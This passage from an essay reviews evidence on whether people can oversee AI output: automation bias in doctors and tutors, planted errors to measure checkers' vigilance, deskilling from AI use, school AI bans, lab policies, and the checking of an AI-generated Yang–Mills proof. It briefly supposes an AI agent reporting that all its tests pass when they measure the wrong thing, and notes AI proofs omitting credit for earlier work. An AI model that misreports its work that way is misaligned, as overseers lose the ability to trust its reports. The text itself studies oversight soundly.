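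Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped more by persuading them to accept correct advice. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%), but the reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this.

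The third kind of advice was a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, which is how doctors often present their own thinking. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. A list may look so complete that doctors don't consider diagnoses outside it.

Written reasoning helped tutors less. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time if they saw only its verdict, and 75% if they also saw its reasons. Without any AI, they would have been wrong on 52% of those items. Seeing the reasons also made tutors less likely to reject correct advice, so their overall accuracy barely changed, but each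 item took them about 10 seconds instead of 6.

Someone checking an AI agent has to follow a long series of actions, so a clear display might be especially important. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Saving time is useful, but a scientist who is more confident without being more accurate may stop checking too soon.

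### Training

General training in AI literacy is meant to teach people how AI systems work and fail so that they know when to be suspicious, but it risks making them suspicious of everything.

This seems to have happened to the students in Puppart and Aru's experiment. Some spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use, while the others read only a short introduction. The longer text did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Its readers accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, while the other group rejected 19%.

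Half of ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were wrong. If the same effects held for a chatbot that was wrong only 10% of the time, the text would lead students to reject about one more wrong answer and sixteen more correct ones for every 100 answers. This estimate probably exaggerates the harm, because students who rejected an answer could not choose it again after working through the puzzle. In ordinary schoolwork, some would return to the right answer and lose only a few minutes.

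Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, so their own experiment, with only 36 students, is not conclusive. But simply urging people to be sceptical does not look promising. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tried this with people who were classifying images with help from an increasingly unreliable AI. Their research centre, TRR 318, reports that the urging did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

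Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Some had attended a two-hour workshop where they criticised a chatbot's answers and rewrote weak prompts. Two days after the workshop, all the pupils worked on science problems with a chatbot. When they used a suggested prompt that left out important information, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores.

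The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start. No one knows whether the benefit lasted longer than two days. There is even less evidence for professionals, because all the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken the same course.

### Accountability

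People who know they will have to justify a decision, or who lose money when it is wrong, have a reason to check more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students monitoring an automated system made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But in an earlier simulator study by the same group, telling professional pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more, which suggests that an employer can't easily make people feel accountable by telling them they are.

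The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes the closest recent evidence, an experiment in which people could consult a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying them for accurate answers raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI reached 27%. Because the model was usually wrong, the experiment provides little evidence about how much good advice people would reject if they were paid to be careful.

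Keeping supervisors vigilant may also become more expensive as AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which found that the pay needed to do this rises with the AI's accuracy. If the AI is almost always right, a supervisor who approves everything will almost always appear to have done a good job, so an employer has to offer a lot to make real checking worthwhile.

### Planted errors

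An employer can plant errors to find out whether a supervisor is really checking. Airport security already does something like this, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The method also gives checkers more errors to find, which should help them stay alert.

A school could add 20 scripts with wrong AI marks to the 1,000 that its teachers review. If the teachers corrected 8 of them, their estimated catch rate would be 40%, but with only 20 scripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. To raise the share of wrong marks from 1% to 10%, the school would have to add about 100 such scripts, which would increase the teachers' work by a tenth. It would also have to track how often teachers change correct marks, since people raise more false alarms when they expect more errors.

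The effect on alertness may be brief. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewed an AI agent's work on a series of tasks. When a task with a hidden defect came right after an obvious failure, they fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had done one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but if the pattern is real, an occasional planted error would measure vigilance without doing much to maintain it. People who had missed a defect often felt very confident, and seeing the outcome did not correct their confidence in the next round. A school that plants errors should not expect that telling teachers their results will be enough to make them adjust.

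Good planted errors are also hard to make. Litvak first wrote 100 errors for psychology papers, based on a list of 62 types, and found that AI models caught them too easily. Harder ones required deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. If planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high.

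For laboratories, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure that reduces some of these problems. Scientists first establish the right answer independently and keep a verified copy, then introduce one known error. They compare what happens with and without an explicit instruction to look for errors, and recalculate the results from the original inputs to find where the two versions diverge. The verified copy also makes it easier to remove the planted error before anyone relies on the data. Most of the work comes at the beginning, because someone qualified has to solve the problem without the AI.

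### Which remedies have worked with professionals

Warning signals and step-by-step explanations have both improved doctors' results on written cases in randomised experiments. The evidence for each is essentially one experiment, and neither experiment shows that doctors became better at catching the AI's errors. The tutors' results are a reason not to assume that explanations will help teachers.

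Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer has reduced over-reliance among online participants, but in the trial with doctors it worked no better than showing the answer first. The evidence that training helps people question an AI comes mainly from students and volunteers, and holding people accountable reduced errors among students but not among pilots. Planted errors are useful for measuring how well professionals check, but nobody has shown that they keep professionals alert to an AI's mistakes. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 studies of AI assistance and also found that too few had tested the people who would use the system.

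## Does using AI weaken the skills that control depends on?

Every method of making human checking work assumes that the checker could do the task without the AI. People mostly learn a task by doing it. If AI writes the code, analyses the data and marks the essays, the people who are supposed to check its work may never get enough practice to do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an early version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where automating a process takes away the practice its operators need to take over when they have to.

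Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Showing that someone has lost a skill requires different evidence from showing that they never acquired it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly separates people who have already formed a skill from those still forming it. Researchers can test whether a radiologist has lost a skill by comparing her unaided work before and after she started using AI. A student who has always had AI has no earlier unaided work to compare, so researchers have to compare him with students who learned without it.

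People can also feel more competent than they are. A teacher who doesn't realize her algebra is rusty will probably approve a mark without asking a colleague to check it.

### Experts who work with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

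Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues used this measure in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), which Sánchez reviews. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had started using AI for some colonoscopies but still did others without it. Among the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, they compared those from before the AI was introduced with those from afterwards. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards.

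The main objection is that the study was observational and had no comparison group, since all 19 endoscopists got the AI. Busier clinics or healthier patients in the second period could also explain the result.

A later trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

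| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while the AI was on. Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital whose AI breaks down for a few months, but most people who check an AI's work keep using it, as the Polish doctors did.

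The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill. Its experienced doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may have hardly relied on it. Their results are still compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors did their final colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first, and improvement from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss.

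Other studies of endoscopists are more favourable to AI but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI held up over three years, though the doctors could have improved in that time anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study compared only six people. None of this work measured how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes after using it for a long time, which matters more for control than how many growths they find alone.

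### Programmers learning a new library

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

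Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had not averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points, not 17.) Using AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone who used it finished the second program and four of the 26 people without it did not.

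The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code doesn't work), which is the skill people most need when they check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned debugging by making mistakes. They typically ran into three errors and had to fix them, while those with AI typically ran into one.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. The four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven others asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Two more had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions and would have learned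 more anyway. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone.

Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee, told them to work as fast as they could, and tested them within about an hour. A programmer who will need the library at work next week has a better reason to learn it. On the other hand, the participants used a chatbot and had to think about what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which need much less input from the user.

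The programmers who used AI had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

### Turkish pupils with and without a chatbot

Pupils in the largest school experiment were much less aware of what they had failed to learn. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised, then took an exam without notes or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

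The classes differed only in the practice period. Some pupils had their books and notes, others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but was instructed not to reveal the answer. Teachers had supplied this tutor with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The table gives average scores, adjusted for differences such as the pupils' earlier grades.

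| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but then lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points, though the true fall could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Its safeguards therefore prevented the harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than those with a textbook.

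The chatbot's errors explained little of the damage to pupils' exam scores, even though it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues found this by comparing problems that the chatbot usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. The errors did badly hurt practice scores. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and might make it worse by giving pupils even less reason to work anything out.

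Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A teacher who asked either group whether AI was helping would have got a misleading answer.

Outside experiments, pupils also seem to skip practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper discussed by FutureEd, used data from an American mathematics platform. Some of the platform's problems were text, which was easy to paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, pupils spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. Nobody observed the pupils using ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason why results suffered only on the problems that were easy to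 paste into it.

### The wider evidence on pupils

Most research on AI in schools can't show cause and effect. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues identified only 52 papers with strong causal evidence, while the hub's collection held 1,686. Older summaries of the research may be misleading. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier results. All 39 favoured AI, and the audit found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed.

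Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when they have it produce work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and only five were in American schools. None of the 52 papers establishes whether any gain lasts.

Results from PISA 2025, the international survey that tests 15-year-olds, show a similar pattern. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) associates constructive use of AI with better learning, and taking its answers at face value with worse learning, and presents PISA as having confirmed this. "Confirmed" is too strong, because PISA tests pupils once and asks about their habits, so it cannot show whether pupils fell behind because they copied or copied because they were already behind.

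Well-designed teaching with AI can improve learning in some settings. Harvard (2024) reported that physics students who worked with an AI tutor built for their course averaged 4.4 on a test afterwards, compared with 3.6 for those taught in an active lecture. In a five-month programming course for 770 Taiwanese high-school students, those whose AI tutor chose each next problem for them scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those who used the same tutor with problems in a fixed order. An ordinary chatbot can help too. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 American undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar technical topic. Those students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the rest on a supervised test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later.

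It isn't clear which features of an AI tutor protect learning. The Turkish experiment suggests that an AI should give hints and withhold answers. But in Cao and colleagues' experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on the later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues point out that the Turkish tutor used guidance written by teachers, while the American one generated its own and eventually revealed the answer. Schools therefore can't assume that a product will protect learning just because its maker calls it a tutor.

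### Skills that people can afford to lose

Even if AI weakens some skills, they may not all be worth keeping. Few people now regret being unable to calculate a square root by hand. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* points out that writing did not ruin memory and calculators did not destroy mathematics.

Keeping AI as a tool gives people reason to preserve a skill if they need it to judge the AI's work, or to learn another skill they need for that. People rarely need long division by hand to check a calculator, because calculators almost never get it wrong, but it may still be worth keeping if it helps children understand fractions. Shen and Tamkin applied a similar standard when they designed their quiz. They left out writing code, partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct a misplaced bracket, and tested whether people could read code, debug it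 and explain the ideas behind it. The programmers with AI still did worse, so the result can't be dismissed as the loss of a skill that machines can reliably replace.

The argument also works better for a community than for a person. The test in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* requires only that the community retain a skill, so a hospital could let most of its doctors forget how to read scans unaided if a few kept the skill and did the checking. The hospital would have to choose those few deliberately, because every doctor has the same incentive to let the AI do the work.

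### Age limits in schools

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States decided to stop many of their pupils from using AI. New York City suspended generative AI use for pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14), which affects nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's pupils (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for pupils of every age.

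The restrictions imply a view about who is qualified to use AI. New York's covers AI that pupils use themselves, so teachers can still use it, and it permits some use at 15 that it doesn't permit at 13. Los Angeles draws the line between pupils and adults. Both rules make sense if young children are the least able to notice an AI's errors and still have the most basic skills to learn.

Age is only a rough guide to this, however. The Turkish pupils whom the chatbot harmed were in ninth to eleventh grade, so they would be old enough to use it in New York. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were adults, and even those with more than seven years' experience learned less with AI. Both groups were learning something new, and a person of any age can be a beginner. A Harvard guide does better by considering both a child's age and the skill the child is learning, according to Langreo (2026) in *Harvard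 Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*. Still, an age limit is much easier to enforce than one based on what each pupil can already do, and caution is reasonable for young children because there is so little evidence about them.

It is unclear whether either district can enforce its rule. Both banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were moving away from the ban by the following August, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that switching off generative AI across a whole district may be impossible, and Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that New York had not yet said which products its rule covered. A school's rule also does little about homework. If pupils use AI only at home, teachers cannot see whether they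 are asking for an explanation or the answer.

### The study that would settle it

Nobody has followed people for years to see whether those who learn with AI become worse at checking it. A school district that plans to end its moratorium on AI could start such a study by ending it first in randomly chosen schools. One group of classes would continue without AI, another would get an ordinary chatbot, and a third would get an AI tutor that makes pupils attempt each problem before it helps.

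The researchers would test all the pupils every year, under supervision and without AI. They would also ask the pupils how well they expected to do at correcting AI-written work with planted errors, then give them the work and count how many errors they corrected and how many correct answers they made wrong. The study would need about 95 classes of 25 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the Taiwanese course, if differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in scores. The three groups would total about 7,100 pupils, or just over 1% of those covered by New York's moratorium.

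The groups would not stay separate. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and pupils would have years to do the same. The study would therefore measure the effect of what schools provide, which schools can control, but understate the effect of AI itself. Records of how people practise could fill part of the gap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) linked the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 with entry to contests that ban AI. Its evidence is consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. But the programmers chose how to practise, and nobody could observe directly who had used AI.

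For practising experts, the study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with AI all the time, with AI except on certain days, or without it. After several years, researchers would compare how many adenomas each group found unaided and how many each found that the AI had missed. This would supply the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. It would also measure the doctors' performance while they were still using AI, which the Norwegian trial did not do.

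Testing both unaided skill and error-catching would also show which skills people can lose without becoming worse at supervising AI. If pupils who grew up with AI solved fewer equations by hand but caught as many of its mistakes, a school would not need to worry about the decline for the sake of control. If they caught fewer mistakes, their schooling would have left them less able to supervise the AI they had learned with.

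## What the principle requires in a laboratory and in a classroom

A research group or school that wants to keep AI as a tool has to decide which work to give it, who will check that work and how much time they will have. Researchers have tested very little of the advice on how to do this. The law covers only a small part of it, mainly grading and admissions in Europe, and most of the remaining advice is based on argument.

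### From choosing a question to training a student

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* has the most complete advice for researchers. Heidari and Mohseni divide research into phases adapted from a list that many journals use to record who did what on a paper. They apply their two-part test, human understanding and human direction, to each phase and offer the results as defaults that each field can adjust. The last column of the table gives the main support for each recommendation.

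| Phase | What AI may do | What a named person must do | How others can check | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Search the literature, suggest hypotheses | Choose the question, and read the papers it depends on | Ask for the reasons behind the choice | Argument, some evidence |
| Choosing the method | Suggest methods, criticise the researchers' choice | Understand the method well enough to judge whether it fits | Ask about it in talks and examinations | Argument |
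| Carrying it out | Much or little, depending on the field | Keep the steps that produce understanding | Ask for part of the analysis live | Evidence for beginners, otherwise argument |
| Validating | Check proofs, generate test cases, fix errors | Understand any fix that changes a result | Ask what was wrong and why the fix is right | Argument |
| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | Decide what the results mean | Ask the author to defend the conclusion without AI | Argument, some evidence |
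| Writing | Expand and polish an argument, give feedback | Work out the argument first, and be able to defend every claim | Ask about individual claims | Argument |
| Reviewing others' work | Check statistics, code and references, replicate results | Evaluate the central argument and answer for the recommendation | The editor knows the reviewer's name and can ask | Argument |
| Supervising | More as the student becomes competent | Judge when the student is competent | Examine the student | Evidence and argument |

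How much of an investigation an AI may carry out depends on which parts of the work researchers learn from. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, researchers learn mostly from combining the findings, so an AI can do the searching and screening. An ethnographer learns by spending time with people, so using an AI for the interviews would change the research itself.

Heidari and Mohseni want authors to divide their references into "core" papers, which they have read and understood, and "skimmed" ones, which they have only consulted, perhaps with AI's help. This would make invented references harder to excuse, because an author who lists a nonexistent paper as core has falsely claimed to have read it, not just made a clerical mistake.

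The best evidence concerns beginners. The programmers who learned a new library with an AI assistant did worse on the quiz afterwards, especially on debugging. This supports having students run and debug their own analyses first. The supervisor lifts the restriction when the student can do the work and criticise it, not after a fixed number of attempts. The evidence for having people choose the questions is weaker. Heidari and Mohseni cite studies in which AI help made people's ideas more alike, but they accept that better systems may avoid this.

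### Testing what people can explain

Most of these recommendations don't tell researchers when they may use a chatbot. Nobody can see whether a biologist interpreted her results before asking an AI, or whether she chose a hypothesis herself or just accepted the one the AI ranked first, so a rule about either is easy to break. Some ICML 2026 reviewers used language models even though the conference had banned them from doing so.

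Heidari and Mohseni would rather test whether people can answer for their work without AI. Science already has occasions for this, such as qualifying examinations, job talks, grant panels and replies to reviewers. They would have doctoral students defend their methods orally, analyse data live and criticise work they have not seen before. They would limit rules about when to use AI to settings where somebody can watch, such as courses, examinations and supervised training.

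Of these tests, a written reply to a reviewer is weak evidence, because an AI can write it. A live examination is harder to fake, but explaining a correct analysis is easier than finding the mistake in a wrong one, and control requires finding mistakes. Criticising unfamiliar work is therefore the most relevant test, especially if the work is an AI's analysis with a known error in it. A group could set its members one such test every month. Nobody has yet shown that scientists who do well in these tests catch more of an AI's errors in their daily work.

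Heidari and Mohseni also want journals to require a disclosure for each phase, and funders to ask applicants for an AI-use plan, similar to the data management plans that many already require. Heidari's disclosure is a useful model. She wrote the thesis, outline, recommendations and first draft without AI. Claude then added about 120 works to her initial list of 18. She published a log of the searches and checked every citation against its source. Claude also drafted several later passages, which the disclosure lists.

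*Robust Passive Quantum Memory in Three Dimensions, Part I* (2026) discloses a much more automated research process. Its author chose the direction, the problem and the overall proof strategy, while Google's Gemini 4 did most of the detailed reasoning. According to the disclosure, Lean checked standalone versions of the main physical conclusions rather than the whole manuscript, and in places the Lean proof took a more direct route or covered a more specialised case. Readers therefore know which parts a person still has to check.

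### Results that nobody can explain yet

Heidari and Mohseni give four rules for findings that are verified but not understood: label them, declare any dependence on them, fund and credit the work of explaining them, and prioritize those that matter most, including any that affect what people want from research.

These rules rest on argument, and authors could follow the first two by adding only a sentence or two. But some results are neither verified nor understood, and papers that report them need a third label, "unverified". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October were unverified at the time. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, reports that around 45% came with some Lean code. Three papers that had none have since been retracted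 because of a sign error. If later papers had declared that they relied on one of the three, their readers could quickly have worked out what else might be wrong.

Even when a computer has checked every proof, people can easily lose track of what the results depend on. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a project to put into Lean a famous theorem that links a giant group of symmetries to functions from number theory. Someone still has to judge whether the definitions in Lean mean what mathematicians think they mean. This work is slow, so people are tempted to skip it and build on the definitions anyway. Guu calls the result "semantic debt", in which the library keeps passing its checks while its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on.

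### Five physicists and a machine-checked proof

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions, the first part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (Lausson, 2026) reports that at first only five physicists had access to the proof, including a Nobel laureate and the person who wrote the problem's official statement. They were one of three teams of "shepherds" that OpenAI had appointed, each for a different discovery. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (DoNews, 2026) lists the shepherds' tasks: to understand and verify the proof, write an explanation that people can follow, check which earlier work it used, and decide how to release it.

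The proof came with a version in Lean, so the physicists did not have to check each step by hand. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported on 3 November that they were comparing the Lean version's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that it matched the written argument. By 12 November they had affirmed the Lean version, but the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

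On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Lean can confirm that something with a given list of properties exists, but if the list is too short, something else might have them too. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but they also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. Wood, a mathematician who examined an earlier AI proof, had made the same complaint in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying that a human who knew of such work and left it out would be guilty of malpractice.

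A Lean expert who knew no physics would probably have missed the weakness in the theorem, and so would a physicist who never looked at the formal statement. Similarly, in an ordinary laboratory, an AI agent may report that its analysis passed all 200 of its tests, but if the tests calculate the yield of a reaction from the mass of the wrong compound, passing them doesn't show that the yield is right. A chemist has to read the tests to check what they measure.

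A group can adapt the physicists' method to its own work. Before looking at the AI's tests or formal statement, someone who knows the subject lists the conditions the result would have to satisfy. They then compare this list with the AI's, search for earlier work that the AI should have credited, and publish what they checked. One well-documented case supports this method, as does the general argument for judging before seeing the AI's answer.

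The physicists also had to decide whether to keep the material private while they checked it, and many people objected to their doing so. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because a result can then appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and that physicists should discuss it openly first. Until then, they will not delay release. They published everything they still held, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. This seems the better policy, since it lets other experts look for errors too, as long as readers notice the warning.

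Most results will never get a review like this. OpenAI chose the reviewers itself, and few problems attract five physicists of this standing. Even here, understanding the work will take longer than verifying it. Douglas and colleagues plan meetings to help the wider community with this.

### A policy for one research group

Ntampaka and colleagues argue in their July 2026 guide that no single AI policy suits every research group, because groups want different things. The table gives their four caricatures of a laboratory and what each would probably allow.

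| Type of laboratory | Wants most | Gives up most readily | AI agents | AI drafts of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Leverage | Efficiency | Training and oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Craftsmanship | Capable researchers | Efficiency | No | No |
| Trustworthiness | Reliable results | Speed | With checks | With checks |
| Data Stewardship | Security | Convenience | No | With checks |

Before a group writes a policy, each member separately rates eleven priorities from 1 to 5. These include efficiency, retained expertise, transparency and privacy. The group then compares the ratings and discusses the differences. A student may discover that her supervisor cares more about the next paper than about whether she learns to program.

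Keeping AI as a tool rules out some choices that the guide leaves open. A laboratory can put efficiency first and still have a competent person judge every result, but it can't give up oversight. Whether it can give up training is less clear, because one laboratory that hires only experienced people does little harm to its field unless most others do the same.

The guide includes a real policy, which the Chesapeake ML-Astro Research Group adopted in early 2025. Before using an AI's output, members must be able to answer yes to five questions:

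- Is the method secure enough for the data?
- Would I stake my professional reputation on this output?
- Do I have the expertise to evaluate it critically?
- Does it leave me with the right level of ownership of the work?
- Does it meet the rules of the place where I will submit it?

The third question is close to asking whether the person is qualified. A sixth question, "Do I have time to check it?", would cover the most common reason qualified people don't check.

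Ntampaka and colleagues also say that whoever uses the tool must verify its output and may not pass the job on. Finding invented references and subtle mistakes in code is unrewarding work, and they expect it to fall mostly on junior researchers and women unless the group decides otherwise. The rule is sensible, but it needs an exception for a student who cannot yet verify the output. That student should either not use the tool for the task or have a named senior colleague check the result.

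They also want people to be able to disclose AI use without suffering for it. They cite a 2023 test in which seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Detectors have changed since then, but a group that relied on one could easily punish the wrong person. The rest of the guide is based on argument and the experience of its seventeen authors, and no one has compared groups with and without such a policy.

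### Two attempts at grading with AI

Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, returned from two days of school trips in 2024 to about 450 ungraded assignments and decided to build an AI grading tool. It could send a student a grade and comment before Swanson had seen either. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026) describes a student thanking him for an encouraging comment that he had never read. The comment was accurate, but the student wrongly believed that Swanson had judged the work. He removed the feature in April 2026. The AI now drafts every grade, and Swanson checks the work against the marking criteria before returning it.

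A few times the AI took off points because a screenshot had cut off part of the page or the writing was too faint. The students caught these errors, and Swanson gave the points back when they complained. He finds that students challenge the AI much more readily than they challenge him. That is a good reason to tell them exactly how a teacher uses AI, although some students will never complain.

Swanson notes that New York City's guidance for schools prohibits AI from replacing educators' decisions. This rules out his first version but doesn't specify how a teacher should review the second. The EU's AI Act will require competent oversight of such grading from December 2027, and it leaves most of the procedure to schools and their suppliers.

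A university in Australia has tested a more detailed procedure. Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, had six assessors mark trainee teachers' portfolios of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections. The assessors were supposed to form their own judgement before seeing a draft from a tool based on GPT-4. The tool quoted passages from the portfolio for them to check, and they had to explain any disagreement with it. They took an average of 79 minutes to mark one portfolio without AI and about 13 minutes to mark another with it. Their feedback with AI covered more of the criteria and cited evidence more often.

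The time saved is so large that it raises doubts about the checking. Assessors at this university usually spend three to four hours on a portfolio. It is hard to see how anyone could read one, form an independent view and check the AI's draft in 13 minutes. Ersozlu and colleagues attribute the saving to less writing. But the two portfolios were different, everyone assessed the one with AI second, and the times with AI were approximate. The study is good evidence that assessors like the procedure, but it did not measure a catch rate or a false override rate, and it doesn't show that they marked more accurately.

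### Grading 120 essays

Suppose a history teacher has 120 essays to mark out of 20, with a pass mark of 10. The school's AI proposes a mark and a comment for each essay and quotes the passages it relied on. The following procedure keeps the AI as a tool and measures how well the teacher checks its proposals.

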